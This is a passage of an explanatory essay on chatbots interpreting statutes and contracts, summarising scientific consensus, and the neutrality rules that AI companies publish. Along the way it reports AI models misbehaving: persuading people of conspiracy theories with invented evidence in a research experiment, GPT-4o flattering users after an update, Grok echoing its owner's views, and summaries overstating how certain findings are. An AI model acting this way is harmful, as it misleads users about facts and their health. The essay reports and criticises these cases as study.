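A textualist could reply that this is an objection to textualism itself and would apply equally to Roberts's poll. That seems right, and Pruss and Allen would probably accept it, since they say AI exposes problems textualism already had. The objection is stronger against proposals to let the model decide than against Newsom's modest version, in which the chatbot's answer is one piece of evidence and a named judge remains responsible for the decision.

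### Models that decide whole cases

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested an AI model as a judge by reusing an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with some thirty US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant or the prosecution, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The earlier decision was the only legally relevant factor of the two, but it had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's character had a large one. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

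Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o. Unlike the human judges, but much like law students, it followed the precedent and was little influenced by the defendant. The researchers tried various instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and a different experiment, about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

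These results suggest that models follow the law more closely than judges do, at least in an experiment. That would help a defendant whom judges dislike. But Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent that a good judge could reasonably decline to follow, so following it every time isn't clearly better judging. Posner and Saran also varied only the features that the earlier experimenters had chosen. A sympathetic defendant didn't change GPT-4o's decisions, but in the divorce example above, its answers shifted when Grimmelmann and colleagues swapped the spouses' names.

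Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. He reported in 2024 that it consistently reached the Court's result, and that its answers were reasonable when it didn't. He has also proposed that AI decide veterans' claims for benefits, with a right of appeal to a human judge. If the AI proved too strict, officials could adjust its instructions until a satisfactory share of veterans succeeded. Whoever writes the instructions would then make the most important decision, which is how generous to be.

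Grimmelmann and colleagues object that a well-written opinion used to be some evidence that a judge had worked through the arguments, but a model can produce one without doing that work. But in the war-crimes experiment, the human judges' reasons were also a poor guide to what had influenced them. Still, a judge has taken an oath, hears both sides and can face questions from a higher court.

Arbitration is the most likely way for a model's rulings to become binding. The founders of Fortuna built Arbitrus.ai, which takes evidence and arguments from two parties and issues a ruling. They tested it on a hundred invented disputes, with briefs written by another model. People then checked that the rulings cited real authorities and resolved the disputes. These checks don't show whether the right side won. A court might still enforce such a system's ruling if the parties' contract names it as arbitrator,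 and many people sign contracts without reading the arbitration clause.

### People without lawyers

Many Americans face legal problems without a lawyer, and for them the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or nothing. A 2015 National Center for State Courts study of civil cases in ten large American counties found that at least one side had no lawyer in about three-quarters of them. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil problems.

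Some litigants have used AI successfully. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a Californian facing eviction from a trailer park, lost a jury trial and then used ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity to prepare an appeal. She won, avoiding about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. The same report described Jack Owoc, the founder of an energy-drink company, who represented himself and filed a document with eleven citations that an AI had invented. The court ordered him to do ten hours of community service.

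Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It passed 500 entries in late 2025, and people without lawyers were responsible for more than half. The list can't show whether AI helps or harms these people overall, because a judge who spots a fictitious case will usually say so in writing, but nobody records the tenant who filed a clear and accurate defence with a chatbot's help.

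Someone who consults a chatbot also lacks some of the protection of consulting a lawyer. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that prosecutors could see what a fraud defendant had written to Claude about his case, since Claude is not an attorney and attorney–client privilege did not apply. The same month, a Michigan judge ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT, treating them as her own preparation for the case. A person with no lawyer may have more protection than one who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on their own, though two early trial court rulings don't settle the question.

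### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, but they have long struggled to define legal practice. In the 1960s New York's bar tried to stop Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, from selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions for passing on property. The state's highest court sided with Dacey in 1967, reasoning that a book addresses the public and doesn't advise a particular reader about that reader's affairs.

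Software weakened the distinction between providing legal information and practising law. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that prepared wills and leases from the user's answers to its questions. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such programs if they carried a clear notice that they were no substitute for a lawyer. A chatbot goes further because it can read the user's own lease and recommend what to do about it, which in most states would count as practising law if a person did it for a stranger.

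In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. Nippon said that a woman who had settled a disability claim came to doubt her lawyer's advice, consulted ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case. It said she then filed dozens of documents with ChatGPT's help, which cost the company about $300,000 to deal with. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Nippon sued as the opponent who had to answer the filings, although licensing rules exist mainly to protect the person who gets the advice.

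Regulators can also act against false advertising without deciding what counts as practising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission found that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000.

Licensing protects clients, who often can't recognise bad advice until they have lost a case. It also protects lawyers from competition, as a monopoly once protected London's physicians. The charity Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. In 2022 a judge stopped the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the charity, but in 2025 an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back. New York may therefore be able to stop trained volunteers from giving advice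 that people can get from a chatbot.

### Readings that never reach a court

A court can overrule a chatbot's reading of a statute, but no institution can overrule its reading of scripture for all Christians or all Hindus. The court can do so only if someone brings a case, and most people with doubts about a lease or an insurance policy don't take them to a court or any other authority. They pay the fee, move out or drop the claim based on what they believe the document means.

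An assistant's mistake about the retired woman's flood clause is therefore more likely to be corrected if it is in her favor. If the assistant wrongly tells her that the policy covers the damage, she will claim, the insurer will refuse and explain why, and a court may eventually correct her. If it wrongly tells her that the exclusion applies, she will probably pay for the repairs herself, the insurer will have no reason to tell her otherwise, and no judge will see the answer.

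## AI summaries of scientific consensus

A scientific consensus is the position that most specialists in a field accept after testing the rival ideas. It forms gradually, in journals and at conferences, and usually nobody announces it. No institution has the power to settle what a body of research shows in the way a court can eventually settle what a statute means. Most people learn of the consensus from committees that read the research on their behalf.

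### How scientists state a consensus

In medicine the usual starting point is a systematic review, and the best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international network of researchers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cochrane reviewers work. They define a question and look for all the relevant studies, from a handful to several hundred. They judge the quality of each study, reconcile the results and write a conclusion of about a paragraph that includes how certain they are. Cochrane's database holds more than 9,000 of these reviews.

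The main assessments of climate science come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. The IPCC calls a finding "very likely" only if it puts the probability at 90% or more, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. Medical guideline panels also tell doctors what to do, so they have to weigh side effects and costs as well.

Consensus documents don't always agree. On statins for people in their late seventies, the US Preventive Services Task Force found the evidence insufficient, but the main American cardiology guideline of 2018 said that starting a statin at seventy-five or older "may be reasonable". The two panels had largely the same trials available.

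Some of what specialists know isn't in any document. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that scientists reject fringe work partly through knowledge they pick up from each other in person. A model may have been trained on a fringe paper but not on the conversations in which physicists dismissed it.

Culpeper had one official book to translate, but an assistant asked the statin question has to choose among several documents and then decide how firmly to state the answer.

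### Summaries that claim too much

It is easiest to check how firmly a model states a conclusion when it summarises a single paper, because researchers can compare the summary with the original. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made this comparison for 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it left out the limits on whom it covered, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

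One trial, for example, found that the drug dulaglutide, at two dose levels, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries did, first with a plain request and then with a prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

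| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the request may backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Models run at their least random setting produced fewer broad conclusions.

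The full articles also had summaries by human experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which slightly overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had contained broad conclusions, this ratio would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

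Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a generous reading of the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the plain request, 40% of its summaries were broad, twice the rate of the abstracts, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. ChatGPT-4.5's rate was 41%, and the difference was narrowly significant.

The test is also strict about tense, and counts a summary as broader than the original if it says that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the original said "did not". Many human editors would make the same change, and it matters much less to a patient than leaving out the dose and length of a drug trial.

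### Whether newer models do better

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models for a related fault, changing how certain a finding sounds. They asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence findings as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Unchanged |
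|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Gemini still makes findings sound more certain than they are, and Claude does so to a lesser degree. GPT-5.4 also changed the certainty of nearly half the findings, but it made them sound weaker twice as often as stronger. When paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, all three models added certainty more often than they removed it.

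When journalists wrote up the findings themselves, they changed the certainty only 24% of the time, though they worked under different conditions. The scores are rough because people comparing the same sentences often disagreed about which sounded more certain.

When Belem and colleagues told five mostly smaller models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were split about evenly between overstating and understating certainty. A user may therefore get better results by asking a model to keep every "may" and "might" than by asking it to be accurate.

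Summarising one paper is easier than working out what hundreds show. Jung and colleagues gave models 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews, so that the models had to weigh the underlying studies. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how many of its statements the review supported and how many of the review's points it covered. The best of the original eight systems scored 0.34, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested later, scored 0.41.

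The researchers also tested products that people already use, this time without blocking anything. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, scored 0.38, and 56% of its answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.52, and 51% of its answers contained a contradiction. Some systems reported the opposite of a treatment's effect or overstated the quality of the evidence. In 18 of the 20 cases the researchers examined closely, the system made a mistake in combining the evidence, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was.

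These figures probably make the systems look worse than they are. A true statement counts against a model if the Cochrane review doesn't support it. No independent team of doctors attempted the same questions. The contradiction rates are also sensitive to small marking errors. If the marking model wrongly flagged 3% of statements, it would find a contradiction in 46% of perfect twenty-statement answers. Even so, an error about whether a treatment works is serious, and the systems could still be making many such errors.

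Models do better when someone gives them the relevant papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 on studies of microbes and cancer and found that its answers to multiple-choice questions about them came close to the experts' consensus.

Nobody has established why models overstate results. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. *Generics in science communication* offers another possibility. Models in that study rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, so they may write sweeping statements partly because they treat such statements as credible.

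### Changing people's minds

A badly worded summary does more harm if readers believe it. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it, while the rest talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average in the first group, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought facts hardly affected such beliefs.

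*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test when few facts were available to cite, within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and of the killing of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had chatted with a model about something else, and by about 6 compared with people who had read a fact sheet. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advice to wait for it.

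The lasting effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the model were less inclined to think the truth about a second assassination attempt on Trump would stay hidden. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

Models can use the same ability to promote false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale. The models had permission to lie except in the row marked "told to be accurate".

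| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12 | +14 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −13 | +12 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17 | +23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25 | +16 |
| Grok 4 | −19 | +21 |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the first. Most participants' beliefs changed far less. In the first two experiments, corrections lowered belief by 15 to 19 points on average, leaving participants 3 to 6 points below where they had started. But a user of an ordinary chatbot wouldn't automatically get a correction, and participants in those experiments thought the model arguing for the conspiracy had the stronger arguments.

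Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less able to mislead people and barely affected its ability to correct them. It could still raise belief by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Claude's results also suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on false claims. Claude raised belief the most, although only 41% of its claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Checking an assistant's claims one by one may therefore not reveal that its summary is misleading.

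OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused instructions to argue for the conspiracies and often argued against them. People assigned to hear it argue for a conspiracy ended up believing that conspiracy 14 points less. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though three of the four companies tested had not.

The experiments also found one advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case against a theory became much less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case for it had little effect on what people would post. However, participants only said what they would share and did not publish anything.

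### Grok and climate change

The researchers in these experiments decided which side the model took, but the company behind a public assistant makes that choice, partly through its written instructions to the model. Grok is the best-documented case because Elon Musk has announced some of the changes to it and xAI has published many of its instructions.

In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University who has tested AI models for years, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok cited US government scientists on the risks, then set their findings against claims by people who downplay those risks. Its answer to a reporter was that the threat's "immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". ChatGPT and Gemini both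 answered yes. Théo Alves Da Costa, an engineer who leads the French nonprofit Data for Good, found that Grok made misleading claims about climate about 10% of the time, and that no other major model did so.

Part of this difference is legitimate, because how urgent a threat is depends partly on what people value, and scientists have no special authority over values. One Grok response also included the point that the planet will endure and that the danger is to people and vulnerable species, which many scientists would accept. But Da Costa's examples also included blaming warming on natural variability and solar cycles, which are causal claims that researchers have tested and rejected.

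When a reporter asked Grok about its change in tone, it replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral" after complaints that it was too progressive. A model's account of its own training is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment.

Other changes have better documentation:

- In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the instructions.
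- In May a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to The Decoder. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction.
- On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and the company updated its instructions that weekend. Fortune (2025) reported that users saw its answers move to the right. Within days Grok had praised Hitler and xAI had taken it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact.
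- On 15 July xAI changed the instructions again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's admission that Grok, when a user wanted its opinion, had sometimes looked up what Musk thought.

The clearest evidence that the instructions affected Grok's answers comes from a version that xAI sells to businesses without them. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, this version answered the same political questions much more neutrally, and its answers resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The documented edits show that xAI could change Grok's position within days, but none of them concerned climate change.

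Many people use Grok to check claims they see on the social network X. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a finding by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that Grok's responses on X matched those of professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. Fact-checkers sometimes disagree with each other, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard, but 54% is low for a tool that people rely on to judge what is true.

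### An encyclopedia without editors

In October 2025, Musk's company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes or adapts from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers argue in public about how to state a consensus. Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles.

Many of Grokipedia's articles barely differ from Wikipedia's. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts and found that a substantial minority differed markedly in sources and political leaning. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic works and news reports made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The pattern held in a September 2026 sample of 200 core topics, where the academic share was lower in 88% of the paired articles. *What did Elon change?*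 (2025) counted 34 citations of the conspiracy site Infowars and 42 of the white-supremacist forum Stormfront in Grokipedia, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia, but they show that nobody had excluded even the least reliable sources.

These comparisons cover all subjects together, so they don't show how well Grokipedia states the science on climate or vaccines. Outdated entries could be a bigger problem for both subjects. Masnick (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April*, relays a finding by the website Lawfare that Grokipedia stopped processing suggested changes in April 2026 and that even a simple update about SpaceX's stock market listing was stuck in the queue. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, does credit Grokipedia with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia lacks.

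### When official advice departs from the science

An assistant could avoid some of these choices by following public health agencies, but that works only while the agencies follow the evidence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long said that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it changed its web page on the subject to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines.

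No study can rule out every possible effect, however small. Researchers can only show that any effect must be too small to detect, and they have searched extensively for a link between vaccines and autism. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no more autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who had not. Another, of 1.2 million children, found no rise in autism with greater exposure to aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines. The World Health Organization and the American Academy of Pediatrics still say that vaccines do not cause autism. In its sentence, the CDC uses a true statement about the limits of evidence to suggest a doubt that the evidence doesn't support, much as GPT-4o did when it had to be accurate.

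Other fields have similar splits. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report in which five authors argued that warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe. Two months later the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". The American dietary guidelines of January 2026 promoted full-fat dairy, while the American Heart Association continued to recommend low-fat.

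Which source an assistant follows may depend on whether it searches the web. If it relies on its training data, where the CDC's old wording appears many times, it may attribute to the agency a statement the agency has withdrawn. An assistant that searches will probably find the new page and, if it ranks government sites highly, may present the new wording as the consensus. Two users could get opposite answers to the same question from the same assistant because only one had search turned on.

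Published tests reveal more about assistants' accuracy than about which authorities they follow. PsyPost reports an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in which chatbots gave inaccurate and fabricated answers on subjects prone to medical misinformation. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, asserted the climate consensus about three times as strongly to a very sceptical user as to a neutral one, while a small model from Mistral hardly changed. Researchers could test which authorities the major assistants follow by asking them about vaccines and autism, with search on and off, and recording which bodies each answer names and whether it mentions that those bodies disagree.

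The best answer to the vaccine question would say that large studies have found no link, name the bodies that agree, and note that the CDC changed its position in 2025. An answer that gave both positions equal room would suggest that scientists are split. An answer that left out the CDC would puzzle a parent who had just read the CDC's website, and might make the assistant seem less trustworthy than the site.

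### What a summary leaves out

The case for letting assistants summarise science is strong where the consensus is firm. ChatGPT and Gemini gave Dessler the answer most climate scientists would have given. In the conspiracy experiments, a conversation changed people's beliefs more than a page of facts did, probably because the model could respond to each person's reasons. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week, and few of them would otherwise read a Cochrane review.

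The case against AI summaries concerns questions that are still open. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returned a range of documents for readers to judge, whereas a model merges its sources into one fluent answer. Readers then can't see that the sources disagreed. In the study of microbes and cancer, the models' answers agreed with each other more than the experts' did, so someone who consulted several models might think the field more united than it was. But the experts wrote shorter answers, which left less room for overlap.

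AI summaries of scientific consensus can easily omit minority findings, which are occasionally right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005. An AI assistant in 1984 should still have given the majority view, because most challenges to a consensus fail and patients needed treatment in the meantime. It could have added that two researchers had found the bacterium in most of their ulcer patients, and that nobody yet knew whether killing it would cure them.

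The retired woman needs a similar sentence about her statin. Whether an assistant follows the Preventive Services Task Force or the cardiologists, its answer is more useful if it adds that the two panels differ because the trials they relied on included few people her age, which she can raise with her doctor.

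## The rules companies set for neutrality and refusal

A company's rules for its assistant partly determine whether the assistant tells the retired woman why two medical panels disagree about her statin. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude as a constitution. Both documents cover disputed questions, settled facts and professional advice, and both discourage needless refusals. They contain much less about what a verse or a clause means, so a model usually has to apply rules written for other subjects.

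### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has revised its rules several times since May 2024. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. If a user asks whether the earth is flat, ChatGPT should give the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, ChatGPT should normally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights are an exception, and ChatGPT should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, as when someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

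A question about scripture can fall into several of these categories at once. Suppose a student asks whether Noah's curse in Genesis justifies slavery. ChatGPT should say that slavery is wrong, and it can state as fact that the passage doesn't mention Africans. People can dispute what the curse meant to those who wrote it down and what believers should make of it now, so the rule for euthanasia probably fits those questions best.

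On disputed topics, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to give the strongest arguments for each position, and to give more attention to positions that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. In science, the two mostly go together. But believers often disagree about what counts as evidence for a reading of scripture, so ChatGPT is left with how widely each reading is accepted, which favours large traditions over small ones.

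Under the 2025 rules, ChatGPT should answer legal and medical questions by informing users, without giving "definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give, and should add a short disclaimer. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, ChatGPT can explain that a drop in blood pressure often causes this and when to see a doctor, but it shouldn't tell the user that they have orthostatic hypotension, the medical name for the condition. By the same rule, it could tell the retired woman how courts have read "flood", but not that she will win her claim.

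OpenAI is firmest about refusals. It says ChatGPT should never avoid a topic only because it is sensitive, since refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT would break the rule by declining to talk about Tiananmen Square, or by describing the square's monuments and leaving out the massacre.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override much of this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model does so, though OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A denomination could therefore build an app that gives only its own reading of a verse. An insurer could try the same with the meaning of "flood", although OpenAI's policies forbid some kinds of deliberate deception. In ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't let outside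 businesses introduce biases that could stop users forming an informed opinion.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to the company's approach. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

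One new passage warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". ChatGPT may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually choose as the user's choice. If a woman asks how her strict church reads a passage on marriage, ChatGPT shouldn't substitute a gentler reading because it expects her to eventually prefer it.

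The same month, OpenAI published its figures on religious requests and a statement on religious authority. Christian Today quotes the company as saying that AI is not and should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", and that this role belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". Catholics and Baptists disagree about which of those three decides what is true, and OpenAI avoided taking a side by naming all of them.

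OpenAI is happy for ChatGPT to suggest readings. Its profile of a pastor named Palka describes how he talks through Bible passages with ChatGPT when they haven't "come alive" for him. He finds that an unexpected interpretation can give him a new direction for a sermon. This is consistent with the statement, since Palka knows the Bible well enough to reject a bad suggestion, but a user who knows little about the passage may treat the same suggestion as authoritative.

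### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment but has a similar default on controversial topics, which is that Claude should offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic argues that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's views more alike.

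Claude may still say that a claim is false, and its confidence should match the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. On vaccines and autism, this would allow Claude to contradict the page that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote in 2025. The rule also leaves a company's model to decide when an official body is wrong, and most users can't easily check that decision. Anthropic also rules out "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. Claude can decline to share its opinion on euthanasia, but it shouldn't present a settled question as open.

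The constitution's most useful passage for religion is about tarot. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask about that separately. In the same way, it could explain what baptism does in Catholic teaching without saying whether the teaching is true. Both are attributed answers, with the attribution coming from the question.

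Anthropic asks for more care where an answer could cause harm, and gives alternative medicine as an example. The Letter of James tells the sick to call the elders, who will pray over them and anoint them with oil. Someone studying the letter needs only an explanation of the passage, but someone wondering whether to stop taking insulin also needs to hear that stopping could kill them.

Anthropic seems more worried than OpenAI about excessive caution in legal and medical advice. Anthropic's constitution mentions possible extra guidelines for cases where Claude is being "overly conservative", and tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is the safe choice. When Claude declines, it should make clear that it is declining but needn't explain why, so a user may not know whether Claude has refused or abstained.

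### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's published approach is for its Gemini app to give a range of views when users ask for an opinion without sharing their own. Meta said in April 2025 that it wanted its Llama models to present both sides of a contentious issue. In July 2025, xAI published instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

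These statements are much shorter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and politics seems to have shaped them. The phrase "both sides" suits a country with two main parties, but not Sunni law, which has four schools, or Hinduism, which has no agreed list of schools.

Published rules also describe only what a company wants its models to do. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between such rules and models' behaviour. It cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, which the company's rules forbade. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow its rules.

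Medical disclaimers are a clear case of practice moving away from a written rule. When Sonali Sharma and colleagues put patients' questions to models released over several years, about 26% of answers from 2022 models carried a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1% from 2025 models. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, models were still supposed to include one. Users may not miss the disclaimers, since a warning on every answer is soon easy to ignore, but a company that changes its practice without changing its rules gives the public a false picture of how its models behave.

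### Pressure from governments

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful about facts, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

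The order criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, and a model that would not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes almost the same example, asking whether it would be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, and OpenAI wants the model to answer "Yes".

The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance makes compliance a term of federal contracts for language models. Companies can meet much of it with paperwork, such as a description of the model, a policy on acceptable use and a way for users to report bad answers. A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay to replace its system.

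The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that sells one model to both agencies and the public has a reason to satisfy the stricter customer. Some of the order's demands are sensible, since users would benefit from knowing what judgments a company has built into its model, and few people would object to truthfulness. But the order names just one ideology, while a neutral rule would apply the same test to all. It also leaves agencies to judge whether a model is truthful, at a time when some official health pages have moved away from the evidence.

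China's government goes much further in its 2023 rules for public AI services, which require content to uphold "core socialist values". Movieguide's *Here’s What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity* describes a National Catholic Register test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model gave carefully controlled answers about Jesus and the persecution of Christians, and at times advised users to "be discreet" about their faith. The test covered only a few conversations, but it suggests that an assistant's caution can serve a government's interests.

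### Advice from religious thinkers

AI companies have also asked for religious advice. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* notes that Anthropic has consulted theologians and ethicists while refining how Claude behaves. The Washington Post reported that the company hosted about fifteen Christian leaders at its San Francisco headquarters for two days in March 2026.

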